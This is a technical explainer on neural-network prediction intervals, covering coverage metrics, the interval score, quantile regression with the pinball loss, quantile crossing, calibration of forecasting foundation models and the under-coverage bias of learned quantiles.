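# Prediction intervals from neural networks: quantile regression, variance networks and why their coverage fails

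## What a prediction interval promises and how it is tested

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a number nobody has observed yet, with a probability fixed in advance, usually 90% or 95%. National weather services issue such ranges for temperature and rainfall, and epidemiologists issued them for the course of COVID-19. An ordinary neural network returns a single number for each case, with no estimate of its likely error, so researchers have developed several ways to make networks return a range. The true values sometimes fall inside these ranges less often than the stated probability, and checking whether this happens takes some care.

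### A point and two kinds of interval

Regression predicts a number, the target, from other known numbers, the input. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a course page on simple linear regression, fits a straight line to skin cancer mortality in 49 American states, with latitude as the only input. The line is 389.2 − 5.978 × latitude. At 40 degrees north it gives 150 deaths per 10 million people, and this single value is called a point prediction.

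The same 150 answers two different questions. One concerns the average mortality of all places at 40 degrees north, the other the mortality of one particular place there, such as Chambersburg in Pennsylvania. For the average, the 95% confidence interval runs from 144.6 to 155.6. For the single place, the 95% prediction interval runs from 111.2 to 188.9, about seven times as wide. The two formulas differ by one term:

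confidence interval: ŷ ± t × √( MSE × (1/n + d) )

prediction interval: ŷ ± t × √( MSE × (1 + 1/n + d) )

Here ŷ is the point prediction, n is the number of states, and t is a multiplier close to 2 at the 95% level. MSE is roughly the average squared distance between the data and the line, and d grows with the distance between the given latitude and the average latitude in the data. As n grows, 1/n and d shrink towards zero, and the confidence interval narrows around the line. The extra 1 in the second formula remains because individual places scatter around the line no matter how well we know it.

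In the notation of Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, each observation is y = f(x) + ε, an unknown function of the input plus noise. If f̂ is the fitted function, the error of a prediction splits into two parts:

y − f̂(x) = ε + ( f(x) − f̂(x) )

Doubt about the first part is noise uncertainty (often called aleatoric), the spread that would remain even if we knew the true function. Doubt about the second part is model uncertainty (epistemic), which more data would reduce. In the mortality example, the noise has a standard deviation of about 19 deaths per 10 million, while the height of the line at 40 degrees is uncertain by only 2.7, so nearly all the width of the prediction interval comes from noise. The balance can be quite different for a flexible model with few data near the input. Model uncertainty may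 also arise because the true function lies outside the family of functions the model can represent, or because training fails to find the best member of that family. Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, give a practical reason for separating noise and model uncertainty. The two call for different remedies, since collecting more data doesn't reduce noise.

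The formula for the prediction interval depends heavily on normally distributed noise, as Penn State warns. It also assumes a straight-line relationship and noise with the same variance everywhere. None of these assumptions is guaranteed to hold for the data used to train neural networks.

### What a network learns, and why testing needs other data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the simplest kind, each of several dozen hidden units passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed curve, and the output is a weighted sum of the results. A loss function assigns a number to each pair of prediction and target, larger for worse predictions. Regression usually uses the squared error (y − ŷ)², whose average is smallest when the network outputs the mean of the target at each input. The training program starts with random parameters. It computes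 the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, on some of the data, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. With a different loss, the same procedure fits the network to a different property of the target, and most methods for producing intervals use this.

A neural network can fit the noise in its training data. When it does, its errors are smaller on the training rows than on new ones, and intervals matched to the training errors are too narrow. A widely used test procedure, which Sluijterman and colleagues trace to Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), takes ten public data sets, trains on 90% of the rows and tests on the remaining 10%. One of the ten, on Boston house prices, has 506 rows and 13 inputs. The standard network for it has 50 hidden units and 751 parameters for about 455 training rows,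 so it is large enough to fit the noise in individual rows.

A fair test of prediction intervals uses held-out data, meaning labelled cases not used in training. Researchers measure final performance on one part of this data, the test set. Some methods need another part, the calibration set, to correct the intervals after training, and it must not overlap with the test set.

### Coverage on average and coverage for one input

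The quantile of a distribution at level τ is the value with a share τ of the distribution below it, so the median is the quantile at τ = 0.5. A prediction interval with nominal level 1 − α, where α is the allowed miss rate, usually runs from the quantile at α/2 to the quantile at 1 − α/2 of the target's distribution at the given input. The correct endpoints therefore generally change with the input. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and the endpoints are the quantiles at τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95, so the target should fall below the interval in 5% of cases and above it in another 5%.

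Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, state the common aim as marginal coverage:

P( Y lies in C(X) ) ≥ 1 − α

where C(X) is the interval for input X. The probability averages over all new cases. Conditional coverage is the same probability for one fixed input x, or for one group of inputs:

P( Y lies in C(x), given X = x )

Under-coverage is coverage below the nominal level, on either reading.

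An interval can have the right coverage over all inputs and the wrong coverage within groups of them. Suppose that half of all inputs have normal noise with standard deviation 1, the other half have normal noise with standard deviation 3, and the model knows the true mean exactly. An interval of ±3.85 around the mean, the same for every input, covers 90% of all targets. It covers practically 100% in the quiet half but only 80% in the noisy half, where 3.85 is just 1.28 standard deviations. A user whose cases all come from the noisy half will therefore see twice the intended rate of misses. The interval is also wider on average than it needs to be. Intervals of ±1.645 in the quiet half and ±4.93 in the noisy half would cover 90% in each, with an average width of 6.6 instead of 7.7.

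Sluijterman and colleagues simulated such a case, in which the noise varied with the input but the model assumed it was constant. The model's 68% intervals covered 65% of the targets, close enough to pass most checks, even though they were too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others. They add that adjusting a single setting of a method is often enough to make the overall coverage correct. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) makes the same objection and replaces the single test set with a simulation that draws 100 new data sets, rebuilds the intervals each time, and measures coverage separately at each input.

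Real data rarely let us measure coverage at a single input, because a given input usually occurs once, with one target. The practical substitute is to group the test cases by an input variable or by interval width and compute coverage in each group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method can guarantee exact coverage at every input without assumptions about the data. Marginal coverage can be guaranteed under certain conditions.

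### Coverage, width and the interval score

For n test cases with targets yᵢ and intervals from Lᵢ to Uᵢ, the two basic measures are

empirical coverage = (number of cases with Lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ Uᵢ) / n

mean width = (1/n) × Σ (Uᵢ − Lᵢ)

Coverage alone is not enough as a target, because an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the truth, as *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of numerical forecasts by language models, points out. Intervals should also be narrow, a property called sharpness. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) describe the goal of forecasting as the greatest sharpness that calibration allows, where calibration means agreement between the stated probabilities and what happens.

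Ranking intervals by both coverage and mean width can still favor the wrong method. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose noise level depends on its latest value, and compared three kinds of 95% interval on 100,000 forecasts each. All three covered between 94.9% and 95.1% of the outcomes. The correct intervals, built from the true quantiles at each step, had a mean width of 4.00. A single fixed interval used at every step had a width of 5.45. The third kind, designed to have the smallest average width at the required coverage, had a mean width of 3.79 and so ranked best on the two measures. It saves width by shrinking to a single point when the noise is largest, because covering the outcome then requires the widest interval, and this would leave a user with no usable interval when the risk is greatest.

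The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, ranks the correct intervals first in that comparison. For one case it is

interval score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

and the distance is zero if y is inside. Lower is better. Take a 90% interval [2, 6], so that 2/α = 20. If the target turns out to be 5, the score is the width, 4. If the target is 7, it lies 1 above the upper end and the score is 4 + 20 × 1 = 24. A target of 6.1 would score 6, so near misses cost little and distant ones a great deal. Some older work, including Gneiting and Raftery's, puts a minus sign in front and treats higher scores as better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent literature has settled on lower-is-better.

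A forecaster cannot lower this score by making every interval wide, or every interval narrow. Suppose we push the upper end of a 90% interval outward by a small amount δ. The width grows by δ in every case. In the cases where the target lies above the interval, the penalty falls by 20δ. On average the score therefore changes by

δ × ( 1 − 20 × P(Y > U) )

If the target exceeds the upper end 1% of the time, widening the interval by δ adds δ to the score and reduces the expected penalty by only 0.2δ, so the interval was already too wide. If the target exceeds it 20% of the time, the same widening reduces the expected penalty by 4δ, so the interval was too narrow. The two effects balance when the probability is 5%, which makes U the quantile at τ = 0.95. By the same argument, L is the quantile at τ = 0.05. The argument applies at each input separately, so intervals score best when they are correct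 conditional on the input, not merely on average. In the example with two noise levels, the constant interval has an expected score of 10.5 and the intervals fitted to each half have 8.3, although their overall coverage is identical.

A score is proper if forecasters minimise its expected value by reporting what they believe. Other proper scores for intervals exist, but Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, show that for intervals with equal tails, the Winkler interval score is the only one that stays the same when a constant is added to the outcome and both endpoints.

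A simulation in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) shows roughly how large the scores are. The target is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean μ that changes from case to case, and the forecasters differ in how they use μ.

| 90% interval | Coverage | Mean width | Mean interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on μ (correct) | 88% | 3.29 | 4.23 |
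| Same interval for every case | 91% | 4.65 | 5.92 |
| Centre off by 1, up or down at random | 73% | 3.29 | 6.55 |
| Centred on −μ | 56% | 3.29 | 14.55 |

The first two rows have nearly the same coverage but clearly different scores. The intervals in the bottom two rows are as wide as the correct ones but score worse because they are in the wrong place.

The score is also in the units of the target, so scores for house prices and wine ratings can't be compared, and within one collection the largest quantities dominate the average. *QuantSightBench* takes logarithms first for that reason. Nor can a single score show why a method did badly. Allen and colleagues split the mean score into the score from using one fixed interval for all cases, minus a term for the useful information in the forecasts, plus a term for their miscalibration. Applied to eight methods on three public data sets, the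 split showed some miscalibration for every method, although all had roughly the right overall coverage. This result is only suggestive, because in a finite sample the miscalibration term is slightly above zero even for perfect forecasts.

### How exact a coverage figure is

Look again at the first row of the table. Those intervals are correct by construction, and yet they covered 88%. The simulation used 1,000 cases, and chance alone moves the result by about that much. Each test case is either a hit or a miss, so if the true coverage is 90% and the cases are independent, the measured share has a standard error of

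√( 0.9 × 0.1 / n )

At n = 1,000 the standard error is just under 1 percentage point, so the measured 88% is about two standard errors below 90%. At n = 200 the standard error is about 2 points, and a measured coverage between 86% and 94% is compatible with a true 90%. At n = 10,000 it is 0.3 points, and a measured 88% would be solid evidence of under-coverage.

Several of the standard data sets are small enough for this to matter. The smallest of the ten, on the resistance of sailing yachts, has 308 rows. Testing on a tenth of them gives 31 test cases and a standard error of 5.4 points. The usual procedure averages over 20 random splits, but this helps less than it seems to because the splits reuse the same 308 rows. Even if every row served as a test case exactly once, the standard error would be 1.7 points. For the protein data set, which has 45,730 rows, a single split gives a standard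 error of 0.4 points.

Coverage by group is even noisier. If 1,000 test cases are split into ten groups of 100, the standard error in each group is 3 points. Even if true coverage were 90% in all ten, at least one group would have measured coverage of 85% or less in about half of all such tests. Low coverage in a single group is therefore weak evidence of a real problem unless the group is large or its coverage is also low on other data.

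The formula accounts only for random variation in which test cases are drawn. Retraining the network from different random starting parameters, or on another sample, produces different intervals with a different true coverage, and measuring this variation requires training the network repeatedly. In nearly all of these procedures, the test set also comes from the same source as the training data, so the measured coverage applies to new cases of the same kind but may not hold when the inputs change.

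## Networks that learn quantiles

The interval score rewards endpoints that are the true quantiles at each input, so the most direct approach is to train a network to output those quantiles. This requires changing only the loss function. Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced the method, quantile regression, in 1978 for quantiles that are linear functions of the input. James Taylor (2000) replaced the linear function with a neural network to estimate the distribution of financial returns. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the noise, so its intervals can be lopsided and can widen or narrow with the input.

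### The pinball loss

For a prediction q, a target y and a quantile level τ, the pinball loss is

τ × (y − q) if y ≥ q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if y < q

At τ = 0.5 the two weights are equal and the loss is half the absolute error. At τ = 0.9, a prediction that is 1 too low costs 0.9 and a prediction that is 1 too high costs only 0.1, so the best prediction lies well above the middle of the distribution. To find out where, let f be the density of the target and F(q) the probability that the target is at most q. The expected loss is

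E(q) = τ × ∫_q^∞ (y − q) f(y) dy + (1 − τ) × ∫_−∞^q (q − y) f(y) dy

Now differentiate with respect to q. The moving limits of the integrals contribute nothing, because both integrands are zero at y = q. What remains is

E′(q) = −τ × (1 − F(q)) + (1 − τ) × F(q) = F(q) − τ

As q increases, the expected loss falls while F(q) is below τ and rises once F(q) is above it. The minimum is therefore at F(q) = τ, where q is the quantile at level τ.

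The numbers 1 to 10 can serve as a check, with τ = 0.9. For any q from 9 to 10, the numbers 1 to 9 contribute 0.1 × (9q − 45) to the total loss, and the number 10 contributes 0.9 × (10 − q). The terms in q cancel, so the total is 4.5 and the average is 0.45. The average is higher, 0.55, at both q = 8 and q = 11. So every q from 9 to 10 is a minimiser, and by convention statisticians take the smallest, 9.

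The derivative of the quantile loss for a single case depends on whether the target is above or below the prediction, but not on how far away it is. A target above pushes the prediction up with strength τ, and a target below pushes it down with strength 1 − τ. At τ = 0.95, these pushes balance when 19 targets lie below the prediction for every one above. Because distance doesn't matter, a few extreme targets have far less influence than they would under squared error.

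The interval score equals 2/α times the sum of two pinball losses, one for the lower end of the interval at level α/2 and one for the upper end at level 1 − α/2. A network that minimises the pinball loss at τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95 is therefore minimising the interval score of its 90% intervals.

So far q has been a single number, but it can also be a function of the input. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (2026) states that, among all functions of the input, the one with the smallest expected pinball loss gives the correct quantile at every input. A network trained on a finite sample only approximates that function, and its intervals usually cover less than the nominal level on new data.

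### One network, several quantiles

The usual quantile network computes one set of hidden features from the input and has a separate output for each quantile level, which is a weighted sum of those features. Nareklishvili, Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Generative Quantile Bayesian Prediction*, write its training loss as the pinball loss summed over all levels and training cases. The outputs for τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95 are the ends of a 90% interval. Large models also use this design. The forecasting model in *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026), for example, computes nine quantiles for each future time step with nine linear outputs on one shared representation.

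Sharing layers between quantiles saves many parameters. The standard network for the Boston house prices has 751 parameters, of which only 51 belong to the output. Adding a second quantile adds 51 more, bringing the total to 802, while two separate networks would have 1,502. The shared layers also learn from all quantile levels at once, which should help the outer quantiles most, since few data points directly inform them.

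The size of the pinball loss depends on the quantile level and the target's distribution, as *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) points out. For normal noise with standard deviation 1, the smallest achievable expected loss is 0.40 at the median, 0.10 at τ = 0.95 and 0.014 at τ = 0.995. In an unweighted sum of the losses, the median and nearby levels therefore dominate the training of the shared layers, although the outer levels form the interval.

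Quantile levels that leave equal probability in each tail don't always give the best interval. Su, Ting and Ansel (2018), in *Tight Prediction Intervals Using Expanded Interval Minimization*, trained a network with two outputs on the sale prices of 634,328 internet domain names and on the release years of 515,345 songs. Levels of 0.1 and 0.9, the natural choice for 80% coverage, gave sub-optimal intervals, so the researchers searched a grid of level pairs instead. Skewed targets are a likely reason. Domain prices have a median of $1,000 and a mean of $1,971, and when a distribution has one long tail, the equal-tailed interval isn't the shortest. With an exponential distribution of mean 1, the equal-tailed 80% interval runs from 0.11 to 2.30, while the interval from 0 to 1.61 also contains 80%. Relaxed quantile regression lets the levels vary from one input to the next.

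With the levels tuned and every method's intervals rescaled to cover exactly 80%, the quantile network's intervals for domain prices had a mean width of $2,402, compared with $2,735 for a network that predicted a variance and $2,480 for an ensemble of 200 networks. At 90% coverage, the ensemble's intervals were slightly narrower than the quantile network's, at $3,437 against $3,485. On the songs, the quantile network's intervals were the narrowest at both levels. Because of the rescaling, these figures don't show how often the raw intervals would have contained the true value.

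### The quantile level as an input

A network with fixed outputs gives only the quantile levels chosen before training, so a user who later wants an 80% interval from a network trained for 90% has to retrain or interpolate. The alternative is to make the level τ an input, so that the network becomes a function q(x, τ), and train it on the pinball loss averaged over all levels between 0 and 1. That average can't be computed exactly for a neural network, so it is estimated from random levels. Brando, Gimeno and Vitrià (2022) describe the procedure in *Deep Non-Crossing Quantiles through the Partial Derivative*. Each training step draws a set of values of τ uniformly between 0 and 1, feeds them in along with the inputs, and applies to each output the pinball loss for its own τ. After training, a user gets a 90% interval by evaluating the network at τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95, and any other interval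 in the same way.

Two versions are well known. Dabney and colleagues developed implicit quantile networks in 2018 for reinforcement learning, where the target is the total future reward. Their network passes τ through a set of cosine functions before combining it with the input's features. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz published simultaneous quantile regression in 2019 for ordinary regression problems. Their network takes τ directly as an extra input.

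Uniform sampling of τ spreads the training over all quantile levels, and only one draw in a hundred is above 0.99. A user interested in a single interval therefore gets a network trained mostly on other levels. The loss also does not force q(x, τ) to increase with τ.

### When quantiles cross

Suppose a network predicts 7 for τ = 0.4 and 6 for τ = 0.5. Then 40% of targets should lie below 7 and 50% below 6, which is impossible. Statisticians call this quantile crossing. If the two ends of an interval cross, the lower end lies above the upper end and the interval is empty.

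Separate outputs can cross because the loss has one term per quantile level and no term that compares two levels. With a single input and no hidden layers, each output is a straight line, and two lines with different slopes must cross somewhere, though often far from the data. Hidden layers let the outputs curve, so they can cross among the data as well. Crossing is most likely where the true quantiles are close together or training data are scarce.

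How often predicted quantiles cross depends heavily on the levels and the data. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) reports that fitting 100 quantiles independently can produce at least one crossing for more than 80% of observations when the noise varies with the input. This is a strict count, because one wrongly ordered pair among the 99 neighbouring pairs is enough. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) examined the nine outputs of TimesFM-3, a forecasting model from Google Research, and found crossings in 32% to 46% of forecast steps for simulated demand that is zero about 70% of the time, but practically none for eight other kinds of series. Most of the true quantiles in the demand series are zero, so tiny errors are probably enough to put the predictions in the wrong order, and such crossings do little harm.

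The cheapest remedy is to sort the predicted values. A short calculation shows that this never hurts by the measure used in training. The pinball loss can be written as τ × (y − q) plus the larger of q − y and 0. Let the prediction at a lower level τ₁ be a and the prediction at a higher level τ₂ be b, with a > b. Swapping them leaves the total of the second parts unchanged and lowers the total of the first parts by

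(τ₂ − τ₁) × (a − b)

In the example with 7 and 6, sorting lowers the summed loss by 0.1, whatever the target is. But Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) warn in *TabICLv2* that sorting can break the link between a value and the level the network computed it for, and so distort the shape of the distribution. They also consider isotonic regression, which replaces wrongly ordered neighbours with their average and gives the ordered values closest to the originals in squared distance. They sort by default because isotonic regression is slower on graphics processors and crossings are rare in their model. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* objects that values corrected by isotonic regression no longer minimise the original loss. That is a weak objection to using them for prediction, because averaging a crossed pair also lowers the summed loss. More seriously, both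 corrections repair only the order of the values. Where the curves crossed, at least one was wrong, and it may still be wrong after the correction.

Another remedy is to add a penalty to the loss whenever a lower quantile exceeds a higher one. This adds a weight to tune and does not guarantee that the quantiles stay in order. Brando and colleagues counted crossings for an implicit quantile network on public data sets. On the protein data, the count ranged from 57,554 to 87,096 across the train-test splits. With a penalty on crossed pairs, it still ranged from 42,461 to 77,603. With a penalty on the slope in τ, the count rose.

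Guaranteeing the order of the quantiles requires a different output layer. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction*, predict patients' survival times using a network that outputs the lowest quantile and a series of steps. Each step u passes through the softplus function, log(1 + eᵘ), which is always positive, and each higher quantile is the one below it plus the next positive step. If the lowest quantile is 2 and the raw steps are −1 and 0.5, the positive steps are 0.31 and 0.97, and the quantiles are 2, 2.31 and 3.29. No input can put them in the wrong order. This adds negligible computation, but an error in a low step shifts every quantile above it unless other steps compensate. Two quantiles can also never be equal, even where they should be, as in the demand series. The method's intervals came closer to nominal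 coverage than its competitors' on all six groups of patients, but the competitors differed in other ways too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the ordering.

For networks with τ as an input, the equivalent is a network whose output can only increase with τ. One way to ensure this is to allow only positive weights on every path from τ to the output. This restricts the functions the network can represent, which can reduce accuracy. On the protein data, Brando and colleagues measured a log-likelihood of −36,600 for such a network and −27,924 for an unrestricted one, where higher means the predicted distribution fits the test targets better. On several other data sets, the restricted network did as well or better. Their own method trains a network to output the slope of the quantile function in τ, forces the slope to be positive at a fixed set of levels, and integrates a polynomial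 through those values. It had the best log-likelihood of all the quantile models on all eight data sets they compared. However, the slope is guaranteed to be positive only at the fixed levels. Between them, the polynomial can fall below zero, which puts quantiles out of order, and preventing that may require a higher degree and therefore more parameters.

Statisticians have also tried fitting all quantile levels jointly under ordering constraints, without neural networks. In preliminary experiments, *A Review on Quantile Regression for Stochastic Computer Experiments* (2019) found that this was no more accurate than fitting each level independently and took considerably more computation. For a single 90% interval, whose ends are normally far apart, sorting the predicted quantiles is probably enough. Built-in guarantees of ordering matter more when the application needs the whole distribution.

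### Extreme quantiles

A 99% interval runs from the τ = 0.005 quantile to the τ = 0.995 quantile, so only one training point in 200 should lie above the upper curve. For the Boston house prices, with about 455 training rows, that means two or three points in a 13-dimensional input space. For most input values, hardly any data determine how high the curve should be.

For a sample of the numbers 1 to 10, the pinball loss is smallest at q = 10 for both τ = 0.95 and τ = 0.995. Any level above 0.9 gives this same answer, the largest value in the sample, because the ten numbers contain no information about how far the distribution extends beyond them.

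Larger samples help, but slowly. The standard error of a quantile estimated from n independent values is roughly

√( τ(1 − τ) / n ) / f(q)

where f(q) is the density at the quantile. For 1,000 values from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, it is 0.04 at the median, 0.07 at τ = 0.95 and 0.15 at τ = 0.995. Distributions with heavier tails have less density out there and larger errors. These figures are for a single fixed quantile, and a network has to estimate one for every input.

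Training is also less steady in the tails, because networks usually learn from small batches of cases. If the curve for τ = 0.995 is in the right place, about 61% of batches of 100 cases contain no target above it. Most steps therefore push the curve down a little, and an occasional one pushes it up a lot. The loss is also flat in the tails. If the noise is normal, a small error at τ = 0.995 raises the average loss about 28 times less than an error of the same size at the median, so a network can get an extreme quantile badly wrong with almost no effect on its average loss.

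Beyond the outermost trained level, the only option is to assume a shape for the tail. TabICLv2, the model that Qu and colleagues built, predicts quantiles up to τ = 0.999 and continues with an exponential tail:

Q(τ) = Q(0.999) + β × ln( 0.001 / (1 − τ) )

The scale β of the exponential tail comes from the slope of the 20 outermost predicted quantiles. Each time the probability of exceeding the quantile falls by a factor of ten, the quantile moves out by 2.3β. Qu and colleagues found that the resulting curves closely matched the truth on four simulated data sets, including one with a mixture in which 10% of the noise has four times the usual spread. That mixture still has normal tails, but they are wider. An exponential tail would be too short for a target such as insurance losses, where each tenfold drop in probability can multiply the quantile by a constant factor.

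### Quantile outputs in current foundation models

Foundation models for forecasting are large networks that train on many time series and then forecast new series without further training. Most of the recent ones output quantiles. *Toto 2.0* (2026) reports switching to quantiles because the earlier version of the model, which predicted the parameters of a mixture of Student-t distributions, became numerically unstable in training as it grew and diverged when predictions approached zero. The new version outputs quantiles at nine levels, 0.1 to 0.9, trains them with the average pinball loss and sorts them when it makes a forecast. The model for economic data in *MACROCAST* (2026) uses the same nine levels with no ordering constraint, and the paper reports the raw outputs, which can cross. TimesFM-3 also uses these nine levels. The widest interval these models can give directly is therefore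 an 80% interval, and a 90% or 95% interval requires extrapolation.

Models for tabular data are more divided. TabICLv2 predicts quantiles at 999 levels, from 0.001 to 0.999. It can learn such extreme levels because it trains on about 35 million synthetic data sets, although for a small table its outermost quantiles must depend largely on patterns from those data sets. Its main rival, the TabPFN series, divides the target's range into bins and predicts a probability for each. Qu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that quantiles gave better point predictions than the bins of an earlier TabPFN. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports the opposite for whole distributions, with its bins achieving a lower pinball loss, averaged over levels from 0.1 to 0.9, than four quantile methods including TabICLv2. The two models also differ in training data and architecture, so neither result shows which kind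 of output is better. The TabPFN-3 comparison also leaves out the tails.

The coverage of the forecasting models is fairly good when averaged over many series. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five of them and found no systematic over- or under-confidence. *t0* (2026) reports that two central intervals from another such model cover 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points less than their nominal levels. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated 7,200 series from nine known processes, so the series could not have been in any model's training data. The 80% intervals of TimesFM-3 covered 81.4% of the outcomes, and those of automatic ARIMA, a classical statistical method, covered 79.4%.

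Coverage varied widely around these averages. For TimesFM-3's 80% intervals, it ranged from 58% to 92% across the 36 combinations of process and series length that Ebrahim and colleagues tried. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 models on 55 real data sets. For each of the nine quantile levels, it measured the absolute gap between the level and the share of outcomes below the predicted quantile, then averaged the gaps. It did this once for all forecast steps together and once for each step separately, because errors at different steps can cancel when pooled.

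| Model with quantile outputs | Coverage of 80% intervals, simulated series | Average gap, steps pooled | Average gap, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 81.4% | not tested | not tested |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 81.2% | 7.4 points | 10.1 points |
| Chronos-2 | 78.9% | 6.4 points | 9.2 points |
| Chronos-Bolt (Base) | 83.4% | 5.1 points | 8.0 points |
| TiRex | 84.2% | 5.0 points | 8.0 points |

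TimesFM-2.5 comes close to 80% coverage on the simulated series but has the largest gaps on the real ones. The gaps are absolute values, so they don't show whether the intervals are too narrow or too wide. Models that predict the parameters of a distribution have pooled gaps of 4.8 to 5.4 points, so quantile outputs have no clear advantage in calibration.

On a single data set the shortfall can be much larger. Chronos-2 also trains levels further out than 0.1 and 0.9, yet its 90% intervals for a set of daily traffic data from Seattle covered only 77% of the outcomes. Coverage also drifts over time within one series. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) measured the coverage of three foundation models' 80% intervals for daily bicycle rentals, using 100 consecutive forecasts at a time. Coverage fluctuated with the seasons and fell below 60% in some periods. If the forecasts were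 independent, chance would account for only about 4 percentage points either way. They aren't, but a recurring seasonal pattern is hard to explain by chance. Conformalised quantile regression can correct a shortfall in average coverage by shifting both ends of the interval by an amount computed from a calibration set, but a single shift cannot correct errors that change with the seasons.

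## Why learned quantiles cover too little on new data

A model trained with the pinball loss fits some of the noise in its training data, so its intervals contain fewer new targets than intended. This happens even if the model has exactly the right form and far more training rows than parameters. Researchers have a precise theory of how much coverage linear models lose, but the evidence for neural networks is mostly experimental.

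### The shortfall in a linear model

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, studied a case that should be easy. Each target is a linear function of d independent standard normal inputs, plus noise that doesn't depend on the inputs and can have any smooth density. The true quantile is then linear too, so a linear model can represent it exactly. Training minimises the pinball loss at a level τ above 0.5 on n examples, with no penalty on the coefficients.

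For a single upper quantile, coverage means the share of new targets at or below it, which should equal τ. The theorem lets d and n grow together at a fixed ratio κ = d/n. If κ is small, coverage converges to a value below τ, approximately

τ − (τ − 1/2) × κ

With ten training rows per input, κ is 0.1, and a quantile trained at τ = 0.9 covers about 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 86% of new targets instead of 90%. In older theory, d stayed fixed while n grew without limit, so κ went to zero and the shortfall vanished. In simulations with 100 inputs and κ from 0.02 to 0.5, coverage agreed closely with the exact theory. The approximation used above was accurate for almost all values of κ at τ = 0.8, but only for small values at τ = 0.9 and 0.95.

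A prediction interval has two such ends. Bai and colleagues expect similar results for intervals but do not prove them, so the following is a rough estimate. At κ = 0.1, the quantile trained at τ = 0.95 covers 0.95 − 0.45 × 0.1 = 90.5%, and so misses 9.5% of targets instead of 5%. By symmetry the quantile at τ = 0.05 misses another 9.5%, which leaves 81% coverage for a nominal 90% interval. For any nominal level the same calculation gives

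two-sided coverage ≈ (1 − α) × (1 − κ)

This estimate slightly overstates coverage so far out in the tails. Solving the theorem's exact equations numerically for normal noise gives a miss rate of 10.4% at each end, so coverage is about 79%.

### Why errors that average to zero still cost coverage

Suppose the noise is standard normal, so the true quantile at τ = 0.9 lies 1.28 above the mean. Suppose also that the fitted quantile is 0.5 too high for half of all inputs and 0.5 too low for the other half. It covers 96.3% of targets where it is too high, a gain of 6.3 points, but only 78.3% where it is too low, a loss of 11.7 points. Average coverage is therefore 87.3% rather than 90%, even though the errors average to zero.

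Lowering the upper quantile loses more coverage than raising it by the same amount gains. This is because the density of the noise falls towards the tail, so there is more probability just below the quantile than just above it. Equivalently, the distribution function is concave in the upper tail, so its average over a spread of values is lower than its value at their average. The same argument applies in reverse to the lower end of an interval.

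If the errors are themselves normal with standard deviation s, the result has a closed form. The noise minus the error is then normal with variance 1 + s², so coverage is

Φ( 1.2816 / √(1 + s²) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For s = 0.5 this is Φ(1.2816/√1.25), or 87.4%.

An error of this size is realistic. With standard normal noise and κ = 0.1, the classical variance formula for quantile regression gives s = 0.54. Of the 4 points of coverage lost in the theorem's example, about 3.3 come from errors in the coefficients, through concavity, and the other 0.7 come from the intercept, which tends to be slightly too low. Bai and colleagues show that the error in the intercept can raise or lower coverage, depending on the noise distribution, while errors in the coefficients lower it under much broader conditions. They assume a level above 3/4, inputs distributed symmetrically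 around zero, symmetric noise with a single peak, and a small error, but they let the spread of the noise vary with the input. Under these assumptions, the loss of coverage is at least proportional to the squared error in the coefficients. In the original theorem, the effects of the intercept and the coefficients each depend on the shape of the noise, but this dependence cancels to first order when the effects are added, so the formula contains only τ and κ.

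### Correcting a linear quantile without a calibration set

In *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) simulated the same kind of linear model with 300 training rows and τ = 0.9. With one input, the miss rate was the intended 10%. With 15 or 30 inputs it was visibly too high. With 90 inputs it was more than twice the target, and the approximation above gives 22%.

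One remedy is to train at a higher level t than the one wanted. Setting t − (t − 1/2) × κ equal to τ and solving for t gives

t = (τ − κ/2) / (1 − κ)

For τ = 0.9 and κ = 0.1, the corrected level is 0.85/0.9 = 0.944. This correction is approximate, so it doesn't remove the whole shortfall. For normal noise, the exact equations give coverage of about 89% at the corrected level. The correction also relies on the assumptions of the linear model.

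Gibbs and colleagues instead choose the level from the data, using leave-one-out coverage. For each training row, they fit the model to all the other rows and check whether the omitted target lies at or below the predicted quantile. The share of rows that pass this check is an estimate of coverage on new data, because each row is checked against a model fitted without it. They then use a binary search to find the level at which this share equals τ.

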